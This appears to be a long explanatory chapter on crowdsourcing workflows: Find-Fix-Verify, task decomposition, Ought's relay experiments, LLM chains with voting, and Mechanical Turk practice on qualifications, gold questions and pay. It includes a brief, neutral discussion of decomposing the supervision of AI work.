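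They called the first kind the "Lazy Turker", who does the least work that will earn the payment. Asked to proofread a school essay full of mistakes about the novel *Of Mice and Men*, one worker corrected only the spelling of "comradeship", the one word that a web browser would have underlined. The "Eager Beaver" does too much. Another worker, asked to reword a phrase in the same essay, replaced one adjective with ten synonyms in a row and left the sentence ungrammatical. Both workers wanted to show that they had done something, and the instructions had not made clear how much was enough. Other workers introduced new errors, such as calling the novel a film.

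From experience, Bernstein and colleagues estimated that roughly 30% of raw results from open-ended tasks were poor. Their later tests found similar or higher rates. Of 126 suggestions for shortening a text, 37 (29%) were ungrammatical. When people wrote their own requests, such as changing a story from past to present tense, about 29% of the results contained an error. In proofreading, 28 of 62 different corrections (45%) were ungrammatical. The 30% figure is best treated as a rule of thumb for simple editing by that workforce.

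Their solution, *Find-Fix-Verify*, gives each paragraph to three sets of workers in turn:

1. **Find.** Ten workers each mark at least one phrase that needs attention. The software keeps any passage, or *patch*, that at least 20% of them marked, which means two out of ten.
2. **Fix.** Three to five workers see the patch highlighted in its paragraph and rewrite it. They can read the whole paragraph but edit only the sentences that contain the patch.
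3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers see the rewrites in random order. For shortening, they flag those with bad style or a changed meaning, and a majority vote removes them. For proofreading, they vote for the best one.

Using separate workers to find and fix problems costs more than having one person do both, but it means each fixer can be assigned a patch. A lazy worker then can't choose the easiest problem, as the "comradeship" worker did, and leave the hard ones unfixed. An eager worker can't change more than a sentence or two. Because each rewrite is linked to a patch, the software can also offer the writer several alternatives for the same phrase. If five people had each edited the whole paragraph, somebody would have to work out which of their changes were meant to fix the same problem.

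Buying several rewrites of a patch protects against bad ones. If 30% of rewrites are poor and the workers err independently, the chance that all three are poor is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. With five rewrites, it falls to about 0.2%. At least one rewrite is therefore nearly always good, and other workers then have to pick it out. Workers might vote for their own rewrites, so Soylent barred anyone who had fixed a patch from verifying that paragraph.

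### Shortening ten paragraphs

Suppose a writer wants to shorten a ten-paragraph text. In Soylent's tests, paragraphs averaged two patches each, and workers earned 8 cents for finding, 5 for fixing and 4 for verifying. If every stage gets its full number of workers, the bill is as follows.

| Stage | HITs | Workers per HIT | Assignments | Pay per assignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 10 (one per paragraph) | 10 | 100 | $0.08 | $8.00 |
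| Fix | 20 (one per patch) | 5 | 100 | $0.05 | $5.00 |
| Verify | 20 (one per patch) | 5 | 100 | $0.04 | $4.00 |
| **All** | **50** | | **300** | | **$17.00** |

The marketplace's fee is extra. Ten workers could complete all 300 assignments. All ten could find patches in every paragraph, then five could fix them and the other five could verify the fixes.

In practice the job costs a little less, because Soylent does not wait for every worker to finish. After a time limit (20 minutes per stage in the tests), it moves on if at least six people have done the finding and at least three have done each of the other tasks. With those minimums, the ten paragraphs would take 180 assignments and cost $10.20. The actual average was $1.41 per paragraph, or $14.10 for ten. Bernstein and colleagues calculated that paying a cent per task would cut the cost to 30 cents a paragraph, and expected this to slow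 the later stages without making the work worse.

Typical working times for the three stages add up to just under two minutes, and typical waits for a worker to accept the task add another 18.5 minutes. But each stage needs several workers, and the slow ones delay it. In four of the five test texts, a paragraph took between 44 and 84 minutes in total. In the fifth, a dense piece of technical writing, it took between two and eight hours. The ten paragraphs can be processed at the same time, so the writer would not wait ten times as long. Kittur (2015), in a commentary on Soylent, reported that researchers had since cut the time needed to recruit a worker from minutes to seconds, for example by paying people to stand by.

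### What the three stages achieved

One pass of shortening cut the five test texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length, mostly by trimming wordy phrases such as "are going to have to".

In the verification step, voters caught only 19 of the 37 ungrammatical rewrites, and they also rejected 15 that were fine. The share of ungrammatical rewrites fell from 29% before the vote to about 20% among the 92 that passed. Word's grammar checker caught five more that the voters had missed, bringing the total to 24 of the 37.

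Proofreading produced better evidence for the last stage. Bernstein and colleagues marked 49 errors in five badly written texts. Workers found 33 of them (67%), while Word's grammar checker found 15. Workers and Word tended to find different errors, so together they found 40. Soylent corrected 29 of the workers' 33, although nearly half of the distinct corrections workers proposed were ungrammatical. Choosing among them at random would have fixed perhaps 18. Picking the best of several rewrites therefore seems easier than spotting every bad one. Proofreading cost more than shortening, at an average of $3.40 a paragraph, because these paragraphs had more to fix. The typical wait was again about 18 minutes.

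Workers found four errors that they failed to correct. Each was in a patch with another, more obvious mistake, and workers fixed only that one. Some failures came from missing knowledge. In a text about computer interfaces, workers did not know what a "GUI" (graphical user interface) was, so they couldn't tell that the writer needed the plural.

Splitting the text also caused errors of its own. In one technical sentence, two patches went to separate workers, and one cut a phrase in brackets while the other cut the main phrase, so the results did not match. Deleting a patch altogether often left a sentence without its capital letter or full stop, since nobody had the task of tidying up afterwards. As Kittur noted, the method has trouble with any change that affects a large area or several connected places. A skilled editor who could see that a paragraph needed rebuilding had no way to do it.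 ("When splitting a job loses information" describes experiments on this cost.)

### Choosing a workflow

| Job | Workflow | Why it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching 10,000 pairs of listings | Independent items in parallel | No answer depends on another | Workers misread the instructions in the same way |
| Describing a picture | Improve and vote | Each worker can add detail | An early mistake misleads everyone after it |
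| Naming a company | Work alone, then vote | One very good answer is enough | Many poor answers to sort through |
| Writing an article from facts | Partition, map and reduce | The sections are nearly separate | A bad outline spoils the rest |
| A job the requester can't plan | Workers divide it | No fixed plan needed | Bad subtasks, unless the requester watches |
| Shortening or proofreading a text | Find-Fix-Verify | Most of the text should not change | Edits that don't fit together |

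Real jobs often mix these methods. For his thesis, Little had workers transcribe handwritten medical forms in three phases. The first group drew rectangles around the places where handwriting would appear, and each worker saw the rectangles that earlier workers had agreed on. A second group labelled each rectangle, for example with the name of the field. The form was now a list of small items, and a third group typed out what was in each one, using the label as a clue.

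### Language models in place of the workers

Programmers now use similar workflows to control large language models. In an *LLM chain*, the text a model produces for one request goes into the next, much as a patch passes from Find to Fix. The survey by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues covered 68 papers on crowd workflows and 39 on LLM chains. They also rebuilt three crowd workflows with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in place of the workers: Soylent's for shortening text, one for sorting items into a system of categories, and one for writing a short story. Human raters preferred the chain's stories to those the model wrote from a single request.

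The copies needed some changes, however. Five workers give different answers because they are different people, but five answers from one model differ only because it picks its words partly by chance. The story chain therefore needed explicit steps to produce variety, which the human version did not. Checking was also less dependable. Some of the papers in the survey found that a model's answers improved when it reviewed them, but others found that models tended to agree with what they had already written, even when it was wrong. Soylent could keep writers and judges separate by barring certain workers from the last stage. The nearest equivalent with models is to use a different model as the judge, but the two may make some of the same mistakes.

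*LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports on a larger set of replications, in which students rebuilt six crowd workflows with language models. According to the paper, success varied with the skill each subtask required, how the students interacted with the model, and how well they understood what it could do. Workers coped better than models when instructions left some details unstated. A web form with two buttons also forced workers to answer in the right format, while the students had to describe the format to the model in words.

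Both studies date from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how well a current model would do any one step. A 2026 model can shorten all ten paragraphs in one request, within seconds and for far less than $14. The work was originally divided because no worker would do much of it for a few cents, and that reason no longer applies. A writer might still want a separate Find step, to see which passages the model proposes to change before it changes them. Verification is also much cheaper and no longer requires waiting 18 minutes for strangers to accept a task, so a requester can run many more rounds, though these help only if the checker makes different mistakes from the author.

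## When splitting a job loses information

Splitting a job works only if the answers to the parts can be combined into an answer to the whole. This is true of a receipt, whose total is the sum of its lines, but it may not be true of a report, because two paragraphs can each be well written and still contradict each other.

### Small steps for one person

In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) had 110 people each do one kind of simple job four times, whole and in pieces, with and without interruptions.

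| Job | Whole | In pieces | Time taken in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up a receipt | Add ten prices and enter the total | Add one price at a time to a running total | Longer |
| Sorting | Put seven lines of numbers in order of how many odd numbers each contains | Compare two lines at a time | Longer |
| Transcription | Type out 30 seconds of speech | Type out five clips, cut at natural pauses | About the same |

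The receipts took about 42 seconds longer in pieces according to the paper's text, but about 19 seconds longer according to its statistical model. Either way, typing in the running totals takes time. Transcription didn't slow down much, perhaps because people who had the whole recording were already pausing it as they went.

People made fewer mistakes on all three jobs when the work was split into pieces. By the model's estimate, they got about 10% of receipts wrong when they added each one all at once, and 5% when they added line by line. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra steps reduced the mental work, since a person who has typed in a running total doesn't need to remember it. About 77% of participants preferred the work in pieces.

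In the interrupted versions, people had to stop eight times to solve a simple arithmetic problem before they could continue. This clearly slowed them down on whole receipts but had little effect on jobs split into pieces. Across all three jobs, the evidence that splitting reduced the delay was weak, and interruptions made no measurable difference to errors.

However, the same person did every piece in order, so someone typing out the fourth clip had already heard the first three. Cheng and colleagues also chose jobs with an obvious way to split them and a clear right answer. Their experiment is good evidence that small steps help a person concentrate, but they did not test what happens when the pieces go to strangers, or when nobody knows the steps in advance.

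### When the plan changes during the work

Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014), in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, tried to extend workflows to design and programming by hiring experts from oDesk, a freelance marketplace. A *flash team* is a chain of tasks, each with a required skill, an input and an output to pass on. For example, to turn a rough sketch of an app into software, a designer draws a mock-up, a usability specialist lists its faults, and the designer revises it. A developer then builds the app, the specialist tests it with at least three users, and the developer fixes the problems they had.

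In an experiment, six teams received a sketch of a party-planning app. Three followed this workflow and three made their own plans. All six produced acceptable apps, but the teams with the workflow needed 13 hours of work on average, and the others almost 24. Some people on the self-managed teams invented work while waiting for a colleague, and user testing sometimes covered only the mock-up, not the software. But the sample was tiny. The slowest team with the workflow beat the fastest team without it by only 17 minutes, and luck alone would put all three workflow teams ahead one time in 20.

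The workflow helped because designers already knew a good order for the steps. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) reports that when the same research group tried flash teams on more open-ended projects, they "kept failing" because nobody could fully divide the work beforehand.

*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine, 2017) makes the general argument that people doing complex work learn things along the way that should change the plan, and a fixed workflow gives them no way to change it. According to 1cademy's short summary, *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, workers could not switch to a better plan even after finding one. Steps that each person can finish alone also encourage people to think about their own step instead of the final product.

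Valentine and colleagues responded with the *flash organization*, which has roles, teams, managers and a plan that anyone can propose to change. A worker edits a copy of the plan and sends it to the person one level up, who accepts or rejects the changes. Three leaders from outside the research group each had six weeks to complete a project: an app for ambulance crews, a storytelling card game, and a website for planning workshops at the consulting firm Accenture. Together they hired 93 workers and changed their plans 566 times.

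Many of these changes would have been hard to foresee. After local users tried an early version of the ambulance app, the leader realised that it needed a new design to handle severe injuries, and the team leads added 15 tasks. The card game's leaders hired 12 poets to write short poems for the cards, then decided they wanted a consistent tone and hired another poet to turn the poems into a set. None of the 12 could have seen the mismatch from their own work alone.

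All three projects finished, and expert reviewers judged the results acceptable. But there was no comparison group, and the workshop project had been scaled back to meet its budget and deadline. Some workers also complained that the freedom to change the plan had replaced careful planning.

Flash organizations succeeded partly by giving up the micro-task. The median task lasted about three hours, most workers charged between $15 and $30 an hour, and the three projects together cost almost $90,000. Workers could see the whole timeline and talk to each other. Even so, most changes came from people with a wide view of the project. Team leads proposed 68% of them, the overall leaders 22% and everyone else 9%. (These shares come from the paper's figures for each project. Its text appears to swap the last two.)

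### Ten minutes each

In its work on *factored cognition*, the research organization Ought explored whether a group can solve a hard problem by splitting it into parts that people can solve without knowing what the whole problem is.

Goldhaber and Evans describe an early experiment in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that ran from September to November 2018. Programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, somebody who had seen none of the earlier work took over. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which a website could confirm. A typical puzzle would have taken one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes.

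In total, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and took nearly seven hours of work. It probably failed because of a mistake in one line of code, which no player found in their ten minutes.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts and spending the whole turn reading it. They made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Finding a bug was harder to hand over because it often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

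These results don't prove that relays can't work. Only 25 of the 40 chains had more than five people, and the players were new to this way of working. Goldhaber and Evans also did not rigorously compare the relays with people working alone. The experiment did show how much of a short turn people can spend catching up.

In 2019 Ought switched from splitting up the work of solving problems to splitting up the work of checking answers. In one experiment, each participant saw a single step of a short argument about a film review, but not the review or the other steps. Participants caught some arguments for false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

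The question matters for supervising AI because a capable system may produce work that no single person can check as a whole. People could still supervise that work if they can split the checking into parts that each of them understands.

Splitting could also help to train AI systems. A reader commenting on Goldhaber and Evans's post described a proposal called *iterated distillation and amplification*. Developers would start with a model that imitates what a person does in ten minutes, since examples of ten minutes' work are much easier to collect than those of ten years' work. Many copies of the model would work together on a harder problem, a new model would learn to imitate the group, and the cycle would repeat. The hope is that each new model stays as trustworthy as the people the first one imitated. But if groups of copies can't solve problems that ordinary AI systems can, developers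 will have a strong incentive to use the ordinary systems.

### A million steps without an error

Ought's players had to work out what to do next. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) removed that difficulty by giving a language model the procedure. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

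Each request to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next request. The human computers at Los Alamos had passed on their index cards in much the same way.

For every move, software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. Suppose the model is right with probability *p*, and whenever it is wrong it gives the same wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

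*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

A model that is right 99.9% of the time would make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a wrong choice on each move to about one in a billion, and raises the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error to about 99.9%. The software also threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system solved the puzzle with no wrong moves.

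The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested Checkers Jumping, a puzzle for which this assumption fails. Two rows of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces of each colour, the solution takes only 195 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini again received the strategy and made one move per request, but this time voting on each move never led to a solution.

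The model got most moves right almost every time, but on a few hard ones it was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time. Workers who all misread an instruction in the same way would have the same problem.

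To fix this, Pushkin and Abbé showed the model more of the job. When its answers disagreed, they had it plan eight moves ahead, so that it had a chance to detect when a bad move led to trouble. Voting on these longer plans raised the success rate from zero to 76%. They also found that different models had difficulty with different moves, so combining models might help.

Both experiments used models that are now old, and the models had no access to tools. Even models of that generation could write a short program to solve such puzzles. The results matter for what they show about voting, and the same formula applies to newer models on harder tasks.

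Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *execution* (carrying out a known plan) from *insight* (coming up with one). Their experiment tested execution, and they leave open which problems people or models can split into such small pieces.

An open-ended judgement may not divide into separate steps. Suppose a requester wants to know whether a 20-page report on a new drug is misleading. No procedure settles the question, and two reviewers who agree will rarely word their verdicts identically, so software can't simply count matching answers. Splitting the report by page doesn't solve the problem either. If the report leaves out a serious side effect, every page may still be accurate. Ten reviewers who see only one page could all find nothing wrong with it, and adding more reviewers per page wouldn't reveal the omission.

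AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have a similar problem. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that commit to steps that look sensible on their own but harm the overall task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that plans go out of date during long tasks, and that agents may then revise them using faulty observations. The system in *OneDayAgent* (2026) splits a request into subtasks but gives each one the original request as its goal, along with the results of earlier subtasks. This restores some of the context that splitting removes, though an agent can still misjudge what the request requires.

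### A test before posting

For each piece of a job, a requester can check whether a worker who sees only that piece could tell which answers are right for the finished job. A worker who sees only one poem from a set, for example, might be able to tell that it is good but not whether it belongs in the set.

| Piece | Can the worker tell? | What the requester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether two listings show the same product | Yes, if the instructions define "the same product" | Post it as it is |
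| Write a fast test for prime numbers | Yes, by trying it on known primes | Post it as it is |
| Find the bug in this program | Only by knowing what the program should do | Explain its purpose and allow more time |
| Write one poem for a set of cards | Not whether the tone matches | Show the other poems, or pay one person to edit them all |
| Decide whether this page of a report is misleading | Not if the problem is an omission | Have one person read the whole report |

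A small trial can settle doubtful cases. The requester takes 20 finished pieces, puts realistic mistakes into 10, and asks two equally capable colleagues to find them. One sees only the pieces, while the other can look at the whole job. If both find nearly all the mistakes, the pieces can probably go to separate workers. If only the colleague with access to the whole job does, the pieces need more context or should be larger. If neither does, the job may need an expert, or the requester may not yet have decided what counts as a right answer.

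## Posting tasks and selecting workers

Once a job is divided into pieces that strangers can judge, the requester has to post them, decide who may answer and review the answers. On Mechanical Turk, the requester made most of these decisions before any worker saw the task.

### From template to payment

To post its two-button form on Mechanical Turk, the shop would have added a title, a description and keywords to help workers find the task, then chosen the settings described in Amazon's *HIT attributes*.

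| Setting | What it controlled | A reasonable choice for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | What a worker received for an approved assignment | See "Setting pay and calculating the full cost" |
| Number of assignments | How many workers could answer each HIT | 5 |
| Time limit | How long a worker could hold a HIT after accepting it | 5 minutes |
| Lifetime | How long a HIT stayed open to new workers | 7 days |
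| Automatic approval delay | How long the requester had to reject an answer | 3 days |

If the time limit was too short, workers could lose their work before submitting it. If it was too long, a worker who abandoned an assignment kept it from everyone else, and others might avoid the task because it seemed to take too long for the money. If the lifetime was too short, the task could expire when a pair had only three answers instead of five.

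By default, any active worker could accept a HIT. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* lists ways to restrict this. Requesters could select workers by country or US state, by number of approved HITs, or by *approval rate*, the share of a worker's past assignments that requesters had approved. They could also require "Masters", a label for workers whom Amazon's statistical models ranked highly, or set their own qualification test and admit workers by score. Workers had to meet every requirement, so adding "in the United States" and then "in Canada" excluded everyone. To admit workers from either country, a requester had to list both in a single requirement.

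The requester then uploaded a spreadsheet to the website, or had a program post the HITs through the API, a set of commands that lets one computer system use another. A timer started when a worker accepted a HIT. The worker could submit an answer or return the HIT unfinished without affecting their record. Each answer included the worker's ID number, so the shop could see which pairs each person had judged.

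The requester now approved or rejected each assignment. If it did neither before the automatic approval delay ran out, Mechanical Turk approved the work and paid the worker. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to keep the delay short because workers were waiting for their money. A requester could pay for an answer without using it. The shop could approve all five answers to a pair and still exclude from its vote anyone who had failed the gold questions.

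### What a rejection did to a worker

When a requester rejected a submission, the worker went unpaid for the time spent, and the worker's approval rate, which determined what other tasks they could take, fell. The requester still owned the work. Amazon's *Participation Agreement* required "good cause" for a rejection, but Amazon took no part in disputes, so a worker could only write to the requester.

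The damage to the approval rate could matter most. Suppose a worker has submitted 500 assignments and requesters have rejected five, for an approval rate of 99%. If the shop then rejects the next 20 because of a faulty form, the rate falls to about 95%. The worker needs another 1,980 assignments without a rejection to get back to 99%.

McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Taking a HIT*, analysed 1,092 comments by 391 American workers on an earlier version of the agreement, and 437 of the comments dealt with rejection. Workers agreed that careless work deserved rejection. But one had lost payment because pressing the return key submitted the form early, and another had lost it for skipping a translation exercise that wasn't in the survey. The comments can't show how common such cases were, because the discussion asked about the clauses on rejected work. To protect themselves, workers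 chose short tasks with obvious standards and avoided requesters who were new or had bad reviews on Turkopticon, a website where workers rated requesters.

Amazon advised requesters to reject only work that showed no effort and not to penalise workers for misreading unclear instructions. Requesters who found that they were at fault could reverse a rejection within 30 days.

### Why approval rates stopped telling workers apart

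A worker's approval rate records how often requesters chose not to reject their work, not how accurate the work was. Requesters had good reasons to approve almost everything. Automatic approval saved them the time needed to check work, and rejections brought bad reviews and fewer workers for the next task, as CloudResearch warned its customers in *Reverse Rejections*. According to Amazon's *Review assignments*, a requester could approve everything from a worker with a very high rate without checking every piece, so a high rate tended to stay high.

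Workers' own choices also raised approval rates. Workers returned tasks they might fail, and those whose rates fell lost access to tasks and had less reason to stay. Amazon considered the rate meaningless for anyone with fewer than 100 assignments, so it set theirs at 100%. Requesters who wanted experienced workers therefore also had to set a minimum number of approved HITs.

If requesters check only 2% of each worker's assignments and approve the rest, a worker who clicks at random and fails half of the checks will have a 99% approval rate.

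Requesters reacted by raising their thresholds. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) found that the minimums recommended in published advice rose from a 95% approval rate and 500 approved HITs in 2014 to 99% and about 2,500 in 2021. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text.) The higher thresholds are only indirect evidence that approval rates had bunched near the top, but the researchers' survey of American workers also suggests this. It was open only to workers with an approval rate of at least 97% and at least 100 completed HITs, and the researchers still had to discard 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete.

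A stricter threshold might have kept some of these people out, but it would also have excluded newer workers who had met one bad requester. A worker with 200 assignments falls below 99% on the third rejection. Huang and colleagues recommended 98%, which was also the median answer when they asked workers what threshold was reasonable.

(Amazon's documentation was inconsistent about what the rate covered. Amazon's *QualificationRequirement* counted all of a worker's assignments, while *Selecting eligible workers* counted only those done for the requester in question. Workers' complaints that one bad requester could cost them other people's tasks fit the first definition.)

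Workers told Huang and colleagues that Amazon had not issued the Masters label to anyone since 2019, although Amazon's FAQs still described the process as automatic. If the workers were right, requesters who asked for Masters excluded everyone who had joined since then. CloudResearch's *Selecting Worker Requirements* reported no evidence that Masters were worth their extra fee for basic surveys, though CloudResearch sells its own recruitment tools.

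### Who the workers were

Amazon advertised more than 500,000 workers from 190 countries, but *Operating an Employer Reputation System* cites outside estimates of about 50,000 "active" workers and about 7,300 "reachable" ones.

Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, explained why the lowest figure was wrong. From March 2015 to July 2017, they posted a 30-second survey every 15 minutes. Each posting was open to one worker, and nobody could answer more than once in 30 days. They then estimated the total number of workers with a method ecologists use to count animals. The survey reached 2,812 workers in April 2015 and 2,828 in June. Of the June group, 593 (21%) had also answered in April. If the June group was typical, the April group made up 21% of all workers, so there were about 13,400 in total.

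This calculation assumes that all workers are equally likely to turn up, but a few answered month after month and many answered only once. The regulars appear in both samples, which inflates the overlap and makes the total too low. After allowing for this, Difallah and colleagues estimated that about 179,000 people were available at some point in the study, but only about 2,450 at any given moment. A more cautious method gave a minimum of about 98,000. Roughly half of the workers left within 400 days, and new ones took their place.

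The fitted curve implies that the most active tenth of workers supplied a little over half of the survey answers. The monthly limit held back the busiest workers, so their share of ordinary tasks may have been larger. A few workers could therefore each judge thousands of the shop's pairs, and if one misunderstood "the same product", the mistake would affect much of the data. The shop can reduce this risk by capping the number of pairs per worker.

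About 75% of respondents were in the United States and 16% in India. Indian workers were more willing to take the survey, so their true share was probably between 10% and 14%. The mix also depended on the time of day. Americans made up about 90% of respondents in the American evening, but 45% just before dawn on the East Coast. A requester who posted a small batch and took the first answers could get quite different groups of workers at different hours.

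### Were they unskilled?

The tasks were simple and paid little, but the workers' education suggests they were not unskilled. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,370 workers in February 2016 and found that 51% of those in the United States had a college degree, compared with 36% of working American adults. Only 12% had no education beyond high school. Among people who earned all or most of their income on the site, 32% had a degree, compared with 58% of those with other significant income. *Who Are the Crowdworkers* (2010) had already described a growing group of young, well-educated workers in India.

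These figures are self-reported by volunteers. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 32% of workers said that questions about their education would lead them to answer untruthfully. About three in ten of the claimed degrees would have to be false to bring Pew's 51% down to the national 36%. That's possible, but people who lie to protect their privacy won't all lie by claiming a degree.

A degree doesn't prove that someone is good at matching products, and practice may matter more. Most of Pew's respondents (63%) worked on the site every day. Pew also cites a 2014 study by David Rand in which the median worker reported taking part in 300 academic studies, 20 of them in the previous week. So "unskilled" describes what most of the tasks required but is a poor description of the workers, as it was of many of the human computers at Los Alamos. A requester who gets bad answers should therefore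 check the form before blaming the workers' ability.

### Making carelessness as much work as care

Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, tested how much a task's form matters. They paid workers 5 cents to rate a Wikipedia article on a seven-point scale, and compared the ratings with those that experienced Wikipedia administrators had already given the same 14 articles.

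On the first form, workers rated the article's writing, accuracy, neutrality, structure and overall quality, and suggested improvements. The second form included work that could be checked. Before giving a rating, workers had to count the article's references, images and sections, and write four to six keywords summarising it.

| | First form | Form with checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 58 | 124 |
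| Articles rated (total) | 210 | 277 |
| Useless written answers | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Anyone can click "6 out of 7" without opening the article. A worker has to open it to count the references, and has to read at least some of it to choose sensible keywords. After that, an honest rating takes hardly more effort than a random one. Workers can also tell from the questions that somebody may check their answers.

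Most of the workers who saw the first form weren't cheating. Kittur and colleagues flagged 123 of its 210 responses as suspect, but eight workers had produced 90 of those 123.

The experiment is strong evidence about carelessness but weaker evidence about accuracy, because with only 14 articles, chance could easily explain the rise in the correlation from 0.50 to 0.66. The researchers also ran the two forms one after the other instead of assigning workers to them at random. Rejecting the invalid answers to the first form may have kept some careless workers away from the second.

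The shop could apply the same idea by asking workers to type each phone's storage size before they choose a button. A program can check that the number appears in the listing, and someone who has just typed "16" and "32" is less likely to press "same product" by mistake. The extra typing takes time, though. Kittur and colleagues' second form took workers nearly three times as long as the first, for the same 5 cents.

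### Instructions, pilots and training

One worker complained to Huang and colleagues that requesters' examples were often "super basic, obvious". The shop's instructions should include cases that people might get wrong, such as a phone listed in two storage sizes, in two colours, or with and without a case. When workers were asked what would have helped with confusing questions, such as subjective ratings, 69% chose the purpose of the question. If workers know that the shop will delete one page of every matching pair, they can see that a wrong "same product" answer removes a real product from sale.

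A *pilot* is a small batch that the requester posts to find faults before paying for the rest. The shop might post 50 pairs with a comment box, read the comments, and look closely at every pair on which the workers split three to two. McInnis and colleagues introduced a programming error into a live task, and 36 workers emailed them within minutes. Such an error wastes less of people's time in a pilot.

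Workers then complete a paid training round, in which they judge some pairs and see the right answer, with the reason, after each one. A test on new pairs can follow. Amazon's *Create a qualification requirement that workers have achieved at least 80% accuracy* describes a testing method in which the requester posts HITs with known answers, records each worker's score as a qualification, and admits those who score at least 80% to the main task. Testing causes delay, as Wang and colleagues found with a test of only three pairs.

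Setting a minimum working time is less useful. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 41.5% of workers said they filled the extra time with other things.

### How many gold questions are enough

Suppose the shop wants to admit workers who are right 90% of the time and reject those who are right 60% of the time. If it sets five gold questions and a pass mark of 80%, a worker must answer at least four correctly.

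The 60% worker gets all five right with probability 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%. The probability of getting exactly four right is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 25.9%, since the mistake can fall on any of the five questions. The 60% worker therefore passes about 34% of the time. By the same calculation, the 90% worker passes about 92% of the time.

| Gold questions | Right answers needed | 90% worker passes | 60% worker passes |
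|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 5% |

If 80 good workers and 20 poor ones take the test, about 73 of the good workers and 7 of the poor ones pass when it has five questions. When it has 20 questions, about 77 good workers and 1 poor one pass. It therefore takes about 20 questions to screen out nearly all of the poor workers without losing many good ones.

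This assumes the gold questions are as hard as the real ones. Requesters tend to pick pairs whose answers are obvious, and a worker who is right on 60% of ordinary pairs may get every obvious one right.

Few people want to take a 20-question test for a task that pays a few cents, so requesters often mix gold questions, whose answers they already know, into the ordinary work. If one question in ten is gold, a worker will have answered 20 gold questions after 200 in total. This works well for the regulars who do most of the work, but the requester learns little about someone who answers 15 questions and leaves.

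### How workers learn to spot the checks

An *attention check* tests only whether a worker is reading, for example by telling everyone to choose "strongly disagree" on one line of a survey. Experienced workers learn to recognize the common ones. PBS's *Inside Amazon's Hidden Science Factory* describes a worker who had seen similar studies hundreds of times, possibly thousands. McInnis and colleagues point out that workers can also tell each other how to get past the checks.

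Workers can recognise gold questions that repeat, because they never see an ordinary pair twice. Someone who judges 2,000 pairs, one in ten of them gold, therefore needs 200 different gold pairs. The shop can take these from its own catalogue, including hard ones, and replace them from time to time.

Immediate feedback has a similar drawback. It saves honest workers from repeating a mistake, but tells dishonest ones which questions count. One solution is to give feedback during training and keep quiet about the gold questions in the main task. ("Detecting bots, shared accounts and answers written by AI" deals with checks aimed at software.)

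### What carries over to other platforms

Prolific, which recruits people for academic studies and for AI training and testing, follows much the same sequence as Mechanical Turk. The requester describes the task, sets the pay and number of participants, filters them by background or past record, and reviews their submissions. Pilots, clear examples, checkable questions and gold questions work the same way there, and the arithmetic for gold questions is the same on any platform.

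The Masters label existed only on Mechanical Turk, and a 98% approval rate may select a different group of people elsewhere, because approval rates depend on how often requesters reject work. If requesters approve nearly everything, the rate will be as uninformative as it became on Mechanical Turk. A requester who changes platforms should therefore run a new pilot and measure workers with its own gold questions.

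## Setting pay and calculating the full cost

On Mechanical Turk, the requester set a price for each answer, and workers chose whether to accept it. A requester should choose an hourly wage first and calculate the price per answer from it, because it is hard to tell from a price of a few cents what someone earns in an hour.

### The budget for 10,000 pairs

Suppose it takes 20 seconds to judge a pair of listings, and the shop wants to pay $12 an hour. A worker can judge 180 pairs in an hour, so the shop should pay 6⅔ cents per answer. The shop needs 50,000 answers, which take about 278 hours and cost about $3,333. Mechanical Turk accepted prices only in whole cents, so the shop would have put three pairs into each HIT and paid 20 cents for it. The shop should estimate the 20 seconds by timing workers in the pilot, because a colleague who knows the catalogue will be faster.

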